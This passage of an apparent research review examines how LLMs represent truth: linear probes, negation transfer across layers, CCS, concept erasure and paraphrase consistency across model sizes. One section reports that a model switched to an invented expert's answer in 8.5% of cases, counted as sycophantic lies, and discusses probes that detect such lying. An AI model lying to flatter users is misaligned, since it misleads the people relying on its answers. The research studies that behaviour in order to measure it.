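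*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the trend to general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks, and Mistral-7B's result matches its rank on them. This is a weaker claim than saying consistency increases with size. Post-training seems to matter little, since the base and post-trained versions differ only at 70 billion parameters, and only by one topic.

Number comparisons support the same conclusion. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the newer, smaller Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements of both kinds separate along t_G but not along t_P. However, unlike Marks and Tegmark, Bürger and colleagues plotted two directions they had already fitted to truth labels, which could hide a competing feature.

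Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on LLaMA 30B, which is larger than any of the 7- to 13-billion-parameter models in the table. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that parameter count alone determines whether probes succeed, although the comparison is imperfect because their statements and training procedure were different.

### Depth can look like scale

All these comparisons depend on which layer the activations come from. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats the negation test at each of the 32 layers of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about cities. Probes trained on affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, meaning that in nearly every pair of a true and a false statement, they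 scored the false one higher. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements.

The relative strength of the two directions changes along with this. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G is stronger and t_P is fading. A natural interpretation is that the model first represents whether the things in the sentence belong together, and only later combines this with the word "not".

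Bürger and colleagues report that affirmative-only probes fail on negated statements, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports success on four topics out of six. The two studies used very similar models, Llama 3 8B and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B respectively, and both read layer 12. If the two directions are equally strong there, the formula above gives an affirmative-only probe an AUROC of 0.5, and small differences between topics determine whether it scores above or below that. This would explain why the studies seem to disagree, and both may have read a layer where the same change was only half complete.

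This creates a problem for any study that reads one layer per model. Suppose a small model finishes separating truth from polarity at layer 16 and a large model at layer 30. If researchers read layer 12 of the small model and layer 33 of the large one, only the large model will pass the negation test. They would conclude that a consistent truth direction emerges with scale, although the small model also has one at a later layer.

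*Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses activations from layer 12 or 13 in all its smaller models and layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter ones. The researchers chose the layer where true and false statements differ most, relative to the variation within each group. This rule is reasonable, but probes may not transfer best at the layer with the widest separation. The rule also gave little guidance for Llama-2-7B, where only the Spanish translations had a clear peak and true and false statements on the other topics barely separated. A poor choice of layer may partly explain the model's score of zero. Testing every layer of Llama-2-7B would help check this, but neither study reports doing so.

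*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also reports consistently strong transfer among simple, negated and joined statements about cities in Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. A model with 2 billion parameters can therefore pass a version of the test that Llama-2-7B failed. The smaller models are newer and post-trained, and cities are an easy topic, so training could again account for part of the difference.

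Probing too early a layer cannot explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used relatively late layers of LLaMA 30B. Those layers may have been unsuitable for another reason, since a model's last layers mainly prepare its prediction of the next token, but nobody has shown that this caused the failures.

### Statements joined by "and" and "or"

Researchers have also tested transfer to compound statements, such as "It is the case both that Oxford is in England and that Lyon is in Spain". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trains probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tests them on statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every type of probe succeeded on every topic, although "or" was harder than "and" for animals, chemical symbols and translations. Probes again performed better in more capable models. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated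 statements to the training data improved transfer to compound statements, and that adding compound statements as well helped only marginally more.

Handling "and" and "or" is a much easier test than handling negation, so these results are weak evidence that models represent logical structure. A probe could pass by adding up associations, with +1 for each matching pair in the sentence and −1 for each mismatch. An "and" statement would then score 2 if both parts are true, 0 if one is true and −2 if neither is. Every true "and" statement would score above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1. The same holds for "or", where false statements would score −2 and true ones at least 0.

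The counting probe would go wrong only if it had to use the same cut-off for "and" and "or" statements, because a score of 0 means "false" for "and" but "true" for "or". AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it can't reveal this mistake. Good transfer to "and" and "or" statements is consistent with a general truth direction, but unlike success on negated statements, it does little to rule out association.

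### A test without truth labels

All the probes so far learn from labelled statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find a model's beliefs without labels. The researcher adds "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and trains a probe to give the two versions scores, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second is small when one of the scores is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which version is true, so the probe may learn any other property that reliably differs between the two versions. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B, using statements and their negations as the pairs, the probes met both conditions well but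 were only 50 to 57% accurate.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extend CCS to check whether a probe's scores stay coherent when a statement reverses its meaning. They tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters on pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how likely a model is to agree with both statements or reject both:

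CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the probe's scores for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ are the corresponding scores for the harmful statement. If s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.14 and h⁻ = 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If all four scores are 0.5, the index is 0.5.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, probes on 28% of layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index far more than rephrasing the statements did, which suggests that the probes were responding to negation and not just to sentence structure. Still, the median index associated with accuracy of at least 75% was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

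The comparison between sizes is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the two groups also differ in age and design. The smaller models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BERT and DeBERTa) are mostly several years older than the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. BERT and DeBERTa also have a different design, in which the representation of each token can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The labels are a further limitation, because a model could separate harmful from safe statements by their tone or social acceptability without representing whether they are true.

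Among the models with at least 2 billion parameters, Gemma 2 is the only family tested at more than one size (2 and 9 billion). In an extended version of the study, Sadiekh and colleagues report that replacing "not" with other strings lowered accuracy at both sizes. A row of slashes disrupted the scores most, but it disrupted them less in the larger model. This is modest evidence that robustness to odd characters increases with size, but it is little evidence that the larger model represents truth more consistently.

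## Transfer across kinds of truth, and whether there is one direction or many

A probe can work on every kind of statement in a test without having found what the model believes, because another probe may work equally well on the test but give different results on new statements. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if a person looking at the evidence would accept the statement and −1 if not. On simple facts the two numbers always match, so a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second both have an AUROC of 1. But if a thief has taken a diamond from a vault and faked the video, the activation for "The diamond is still in the vault" is (−1, 1), so the first probe classifies the statement as false and the second classifies it as true.

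Many other probes do equally well on the simple facts. Any probe with positive weights (a, b) separates them perfectly. Its score for the diamond statement is b − a, so the classification depends on the choice of weights, which the training data do not determine. High transfer shows that a probe is general, but a determinate belief also requires that probes which pass the same tests agree on new cases, or that there is a good reason to prefer one of them. If larger models have more determinate beliefs, equally good probes should disagree less as models grow.

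### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between kinds of truth that have little in common, mainly in the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of statement: definitions (a triangle has three sides), empirical claims (water boils at 100 °C at sea level), logical statements, claims about a work of fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical judgements. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, then filtered them by hand.

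Two further datasets concern lying. In the first, on sycophantic lying, the model answered multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, then answered them again after seeing the biography of an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. It switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time, and these switches counted as lies. In the second, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, which makes true statements count as lies.

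Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes were near chance on the two lying datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it.

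The reversed labels in the pretend setting make it harder to say what the joint probe detects. A probe for factual truth alone would still rank the true statements above the false ones there, so its AUROC would be 0. The joint probe does well on both ordinary and pretend statements, so it must detect something closer to honesty in context. That property is useful for catching lies, but it differs from factual truth, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

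The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern of successes and failures. So having almost nine times as many parameters doesn't seem to change which kinds of truth a probe can transfer between.

### Different directions can give the same scores

The truth directions for different kinds of statement are nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine, even for pairs that transfer almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues resolve this with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes with weights u and v, it is

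uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The ordinary cosine leaves out Σ and so treats every dimension as equally important, although the activations in these datasets vary mostly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (9 − 0.09) / (9 + 0.09), or 0.98, because their weights differ only on the second number, which hardly varies.

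Across pairs of datasets, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but much of the fit follows from the definition. The similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. A probe trained on the same kind of statement as the test set separates true from false almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The result shows that perpendicular directions need not mean separate notions of truth, but it adds little evidence about truth beyond the transfer scores.

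The similarity also depends on the test data. If the second number in the example has a variance of 9 on some new kind of statement, the similarity of the same two probes falls from 0.98 to −0.8. So probes that agree on every existing dataset can disagree sharply on a new one.

Yu and colleagues used sets of perpendicular directions to switch models' answers. In Gemma 2 9B, only one direction in each set overlapped with the mass-mean direction, with a cosine between 0.12 and 0.23. Being perpendicular does not make these directions rival beliefs, since they all switch answers about the same simple facts. But if the question is how many directions can switch answers, larger models may have more of them, since sets of five worked better in those models.

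### Erasing one kind of truth

Concept erasure tests more directly how much the representations of different kinds of truth overlap. It changes a set of activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen label from them. Erasing truth for definitional statements would remove it for all the other kinds too if the model had only one truth direction, but would not affect transfer among the other kinds if each had its own direction.

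Ying and colleagues found that the kinds of truth seem to share some directions in overlapping groups, rather than all sharing one direction or each having its own. After they erased one kind, new probes still separated true from false almost perfectly within each of the other kinds. Those probes transferred well to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind the researchers had erased.

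In another experiment, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across datasets, and the first had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on each dataset. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of claim and were near chance on the rest. They describe this as a spectrum, with general and specific truth directions in the same model. However, a specific direction may not represent truth. Gemini wrote most of the false statements, so a probe might pick up patterns in how Gemini falsifies a particular kind of claim.

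To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along them while it processed 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, and the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. Both effects are small, and the test favours factual directions over one that also has to cover sycophancy. Still, the results provide no evidence that the general direction is the one the model uses to answer.

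### What post-training does to the geometry

In Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Ying and colleagues found that the direction for sycophantic lying was less similar to the directions for other kinds of truth after post-training, which is consistent with the drop in transfer to sycophantic answers. They suggest that this separation may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models, though nobody has shown that it causes the behaviour.

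The result is less firm in another model family, Qwen 2.5. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the separation appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily, so the effect depends partly on how they fitted the probe. The effect also complicates any comparison between assistants of different sizes, because pretraining may give a larger model a more general representation of truth and post-training may then partly undo that gain.

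### Statements that take several steps

The transfer results so far come mostly from statements that a model can check by recalling a fact or two. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies the number of steps needed to check a statement, in four post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the variation in activations lies along each task's own truth direction at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

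| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| F5 | Exactly 2 of these six cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
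| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A probe can be useful even when the share is small. The A1 probe separated correct from incorrect sums well and had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual tasks F0, F1 and F2, even though sums and statements about cities share almost no vocabulary. Transfer weakened as the number of steps grew. A2 probes transferred only weakly to the factual tasks and scored below 0.65 on A3.

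Transfer was weaker when statements required counting. Probes trained and tested on F3 were almost perfect, probably because a model can check two cities without counting them. Probes trained and tested on F4 scored 0.82, and nearly all of the drop appeared once the list reached three cities. A probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4. The model therefore represents something about the truth of F4 statements, but mostly not along the direction it uses for F3.

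A3 may be different, because even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. The model may not have worked out the sum by the last token. If so, it had no belief about the sum yet, even if it could have found the answer by writing out the steps. The study doesn't report whether the models could answer these questions, so we can't tell whether the model lacked a belief or had one that a linear probe can't detect. Harder statements are also longer, which could account for some of the decline.

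Transfer to the harder factual tasks, F3 to F5, stayed low in all four models. The study found that this limit did not shift towards harder tasks between 2 and 9 billion parameters, although larger models might be expected to complete more steps before the end of a sentence.

### Asking the model to judge

The same study added "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions were then almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Different ways of asking for a judgement gave directions that were closely aligned with one another.

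Including the question in the prompt also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts in Llama 3.1 8B. The average AUROC of A1 probes on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, while A2 probes, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes controls that help explain the gain. A meaningless opening sentence followed by the statement and "Answer:" did not improve transfer as much. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements.

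Both parts seem necessary, which suggests that the probe detects the answer the model is about to give. The internal representation of a planned "yes" could be much the same whether the statement is about a sum or a city, which would explain the better transfer. It would also make the probe a worse guide to belief whenever a model is about to say something it does not believe. In the Gemma models, asking mainly helped probes trained on the counting tasks, so the benefit varies between model families.

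### Misspelled and translated statements

When a probe fails on a new kind of statement, the activations may still encode truth along another direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this ambiguity by training a new probe for each version of their data. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. If a new probe still did worse than one trained on the original statements, the activations themselves separated true from false less well, at least at the layer being probed.

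Haller and colleagues found that separation generally declined as the text's perplexity rose. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to a text's tokens. The decline did not flatten when the test included only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge do not explain it. Negation did not harm the retrained probes, which supports the view that earlier failures on "not" came from the probes' training.

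The next table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for a small neural-network probe, on simple true-false statements and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

| Model | True-false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
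| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |

The largest Llama appeared to have the most fragile representation of truth in Haller and colleagues' tests, but this may reflect which layers they tried. They tried only six per model, and in the 80-layer Llama 70B they tried none between layer 28 and the last eight layers. Ying and colleagues got their best results from layer 33 of a closely related model. A signal from an earlier layer may depend more on surface form.

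The slopes may also exaggerate the effect of size. Larger models usually have lower perplexity on the same text, so an equal fall in AUROC can occur over a narrower range of perplexity and produce a steeper slope. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but a slope with one predictor cannot fall below −1 if both variables are standardised, so the units must still affect the slopes.

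The Gemma and OLMo pairs show no large change with size. When Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether each statement was correct, the bigger ones were slightly more robust.

### Two readings of joint training

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train truth probes on many datasets at once. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that set but averaged 54% on eight others. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on three other types. The accuracy of mass-mean probes rose to 70%. The variety of tasks mattered much more than the amount of data, since training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

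Joint training may find a general direction that narrow training misses, or it may build a general probe by adding together many specific directions. Success on the kinds of statement used in training is consistent with both readings. Suppose that each of ten kinds of statement has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others. If true statements shift activations 5 units one way along that direction, false statements shift them 5 units the other way, and noise has a standard deviation of 1, then a mass-mean probe trained on all ten kinds has an AUROC of about 0.99 on each. On an eleventh kind, whose direction is perpendicular to the other ten, its AUROC is 0.5.

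The readings come apart on kinds that the probe has never seen. Suppose now that truth in each kind shifts an activation along a shared direction by g and along a specific direction by s, again with noise of 1. Training on n kinds keeps the shared part and averages the specific parts, which shrinks them to a length of s/√n. The AUROC on a new kind is then

Φ(√2 g² / √(g² + s²/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If g is 1 and s is 2, the AUROC is 0.74 after training on one kind, 0.84 after four and 0.90 after sixteen, and it can never exceed 0.92. If g is 0, it stays at 0.5 however many kinds the researcher adds.

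Liu and colleagues did test on unseen tasks, and accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, which favours the first reading for their data. But a language model wrote many of the wrong answers, so the probe may transfer partly by detecting the style of machine-written falsehoods. The probe is also partly an assembly of specialised pieces by design, because it combines the outputs of whichever attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) did best on each training dataset.

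In Ying and colleagues' data, the good transfer among five kinds of truth shows that those kinds share something. The joint probe's success on the two lying datasets is much weaker evidence of a shared direction, because the probe was trained on both. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which would explain why pushing along it did not help the model answer.

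Model size had only a modest effect in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The mass-mean probe's accuracy on unseen tasks was 70.5% for Llama 2 7B and 73.9% for Llama 2 13B, but 77.1% for Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as the smaller Llama. When the models were asked directly whether an answer was correct, accuracy rose more between the two Llama sizes, from 64.8% to 72.7%, only 1.2 points below the probe at 13B.

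### What a series of sizes would have to show

To decide between the readings, researchers would need a family of models trained on the same data at every size, in both base and post-trained versions. For each model, they would leave out one kind of truth, train probes on growing numbers of the other kinds, and test them on the missing kind at every layer. If larger models have a stronger shared direction, AUROC on the missing kind should level off at a higher value as model size increases, including when that kind is sycophantic lying. If joint training only combines separate directions for different kinds of truth, AUROC on the kinds used in training could improve with size while AUROC on the missing kind stayed near 0.5.

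A rising curve would still not show that there is only one truth direction. Researchers would also have to train several probes on separate groups of kinds of truth and compare their scores on the held-out kind, which they can do with Mahalanobis similarity. In the model above, with s equal to 2 and four kinds in each group, two such probes have a correlation of 0.67 if g is 1 and 0.99 if g is 3, so the probes would agree more as the shared direction grew.

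The comparison would have to include statements on which plausible rivals should disagree, such as popular misconceptions that the model has good evidence against.

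## Agreement between answers to paraphrased questions

The simplest test for a belief is to ask a model the same question, such as where Anne Redpath died, in several wordings and compare the answers, which requires no access to activations. If scale makes beliefs more determinate, larger models should give contradictory answers less often. But larger models are also right more often, and right answers to the same question automatically agree, so greater agreement could reflect greater accuracy instead.

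### One question in five wordings

Suppose that a model gives these answers, and that the first wording is the one in the original test.

| Wording | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In which city did Anne Redpath die? | London | Incorrect |
| In which city did Anne Redpath's life end? | Edinburgh | Correct |
| Which city was Anne Redpath's place of death? | Edinburgh | Correct |
| Anne Redpath passed away in which city? | Glasgow | Incorrect |
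| What is the name of the city where Anne Redpath died? | Edinburgh | Correct |

Researchers summarise such a set in several ways.

| Measure | Definition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise consistency | Share of pairs of wordings with the same answer | 3/10 |
| Mismatch | Whether the original wording's label differs from the most common label | Yes |
| Conflicting set | Whether the set contains at least two different labels | Yes |
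| Correct on at least one wording | Whether any answer is right | Yes |
| Correct on all wordings | Whether every answer is right | No |

Averaging the yes-or-no results over many questions gives a rate. A test with only the original wording would mark the model wrong on this question, although it answers correctly three times out of five.

Pairwise consistency depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of a question with Edinburgh three times, London once and Glasgow once. Three of the ten pairs match, all of them Edinburgh with Edinburgh. If a researcher records only whether each answer is right or wrong, London and Glasgow also match because both are wrong, and the score rises from 3/10 to 4/10.

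A set of paraphrased questions is more likely to produce conflicting answers if it contains more wordings. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently for each wording, about 23% of sets with five wordings will contain a conflict, and about 37% of sets with nine. So one study can find a higher rate of conflicting sets than another because it used more wordings, even if its models are no less consistent.

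### Scale compared with retrieval

Hagström and colleagues' study of the original LLaMA models is a useful baseline. It tests models on 21,830 facts of 30 kinds, such as where a person was born or which company made a product, and the model chooses each answer from a list. The table also includes Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers.

| Model | Parameters | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy on original wording | Correct on all wordings |
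|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas | 330 million | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas | 880 million | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Pairwise consistency rises by four percentage points as models grow from 7 to 65 billion parameters. That is 3.2 doublings, so the gain is roughly one point per doubling. At exactly one point per doubling, raising consistency from 0.71 to 0.95 would take 24 more doublings. The model would then have roughly a billion billion parameters, about 17 million times as many as the largest LLaMA.

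That figure illustrates how slow the trend is and shouldn't be read as a forecast. It extends a line through four models from one family, whose scores differ by only a few hundredths. It doesn't account for improvements in training data and post-training, or for the diminishing returns that Hagström and colleagues report. A score of 0.95 may not be possible on this test, because 12 of the 30 kinds of fact have overlapping answers, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland".

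The smaller Atlas model beats the largest LLaMA with about one two-hundredth of the parameters. When Hagström and colleagues removed the retrieved passages, Atlas's consistency fell to 0.60 and its accuracy to 0.41, so most of its advantage seems to come from the retrieved text. The comparison is slightly unfair because Atlas was not trained to work without passages.

They then gave the model identical passages for every wording of a question. Consistency rose to 0.79 when the passages were relevant, but was only 0.61 when they concerned a different subject. Even with relevant passages, about one pair of answers in five disagreed. Awkward phrasing may explain some of the disagreement. The test builds its questions from templates, some of which produce sentences like "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and every model was sensitive to such flaws.

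In this test, retrieval stabilizes answers more efficiently than scale does, but we can infer little from that stability about whether the model has beliefs, because a person who looks up every answer in the same encyclopedia will also be consistent, whatever they believe.

### Thirteen newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks: TruthfulQA, SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and the researchers turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the questions.

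GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, that GPT-4.1-mini judged to differ in meaning, or that failed a check by a separate model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another. Five people then examined about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements agreed with the automatic checks in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

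Rewording changed average accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points, and usually by less than five, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. Mismatch rates reached 23%, and up to 47% of sets of paraphrases contained conflicting labels. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wordings and by majority vote, despite a mismatch rate of 23.1%, because it gained as many right answers as it lost.

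The Qwen3 family allows the clearest comparison across model sizes, because Faghih and colleagues tested six versions with and without long written reasoning. The table shows mismatch rates in percent; the rate after the slash is with reasoning.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
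| 4 billion | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

On TruthfulQA and the two mathematics tests, larger models mostly have lower mismatch rates, but the improvement stops at 14 billion parameters. The small increases in mismatch rates from 14 to 32 billion could be due to chance, since TruthfulQA has fewer than 400 usable questions and MATH-500 has about 145.

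Reasoning lowers the rate on those three tests at every size. The gain on TruthfulQA may be partly an artefact, because Faghih and colleagues dropped answers when their automatic judges disagreed on the label. This left 275 questions for the largest model with reasoning and 388 without it.

On SimpleQA, by contrast, the rate falls only slowly above 1.7 billion parameters, and reasoning raises it in four of the six models. Qwen3 almost never answers these questions correctly, and its accuracy is only 4.2% even at 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues found a similar split between easy and hard questions in the same model family.

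But in most of the mismatches on SimpleQA, the model declines to answer one version of the question rather than contradicting itself about a fact. Answers are graded as correct, incorrect or "not attempted" (the model declined to answer). In the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning, changes to or from a correct answer account for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of mismatches. In the other 13, the model answers one version incorrectly and declines to answer the other. The wording affects whether the model guesses, which is a weaker inconsistency than believing two incompatible things.

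### Why accuracy gets in the way

The smallest Qwen3 model has the lowest mismatch rate in the SimpleQA column because it nearly always fails in the same way. It declined 90% of the original questions and got the rest wrong. The same problem affects the GPT models' rates. GPT-4.1-mini answered 80% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly and had a mismatch rate of 6.9%. GPT-4.1 was right more than twice as often, but its rate was 13.9% because fewer of its answers shared the same label, which made mismatches more likely.

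High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measure the chance that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If its accuracy is A, that chance cannot be lower than

A² + (1 − A)²

This floor is 0.5 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.68 at 80% and 0.905 at 95%. A model's score on this measure can therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9 just because the model gets more answers right.

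The LLaMA figures show how much the choice of correction matters. One option is to divide the proportion of questions answered correctly in every wording by accuracy on the original wording, which gives the share of correct answers that stay correct in every rewording. This share rises slightly, from 0.54 (0.36/0.67) in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.57 (0.43/0.75) in the 65-billion-parameter model.

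Another option is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If a model had the same chance A of being right on every fact and every wording, and its wrong answers never matched, two wordings would agree with probability A². This baseline is 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.56 for the 65-billion-parameter one. Pairwise consistency exceeds the baseline by 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger, so the larger model is less consistent by this measure.

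The subtraction is biased against accurate models, because even a perfectly consistent model can exceed the baseline by only 1 − A². Dividing by this maximum still gives the larger model a lower score (0.34) than the smaller one (0.40). But this difference depends on the assumption that every wording is as easy as the original. If the 65-billion-parameter model averaged 72% across all wordings instead of 75%, and the smaller model stayed at 67%, the difference would disappear.

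The two corrections also treat errors differently. If a model wrongly answers "London" to every wording of a question, the subtraction counts this toward its consistency, while the division excludes every fact that the model gets wrong on the original wording. These figures don't show whether LLaMA became more consistent beyond its gain in accuracy.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

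Srikanth and colleagues offer a better correction, which needs accuracy on every wording. Let θ be the share of a question's wordings that a model gets right. Two random wordings of that question then differ in correctness with probability 2θ(1 − θ). For wordings of two different questions, the probability is 2A(1 − A), where A is accuracy over all the wordings. The share of the variation that comes from wording is

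W = average of 2θ(1 − θ) / 2A(1 − A)

Two models can both have 80% accuracy but very different values of W. If one gets every wording right on 80% of the questions and every wording wrong on the rest, its θ is always 1 or 0 and its W is 0. If the other gets four out of five wordings right on every question, its θ is always 0.8 and its W is 1. A model with determinate beliefs should have a W near 0, because it would get every wording of a question wrong when its belief was false.

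Faghih and colleagues published enough data to calculate W for the Qwen3 models run without reasoning. The two factual tests have three labels, so for them W is calculated from the chance that two wordings get different labels. The results are approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places, and the smallest model's value on SimpleQA is the least certain.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
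|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 14 billion | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 32 billion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The correction reverses the picture for the smallest model on SimpleQA. Its labels rarely vary, but when they do, the wording is usually responsible.

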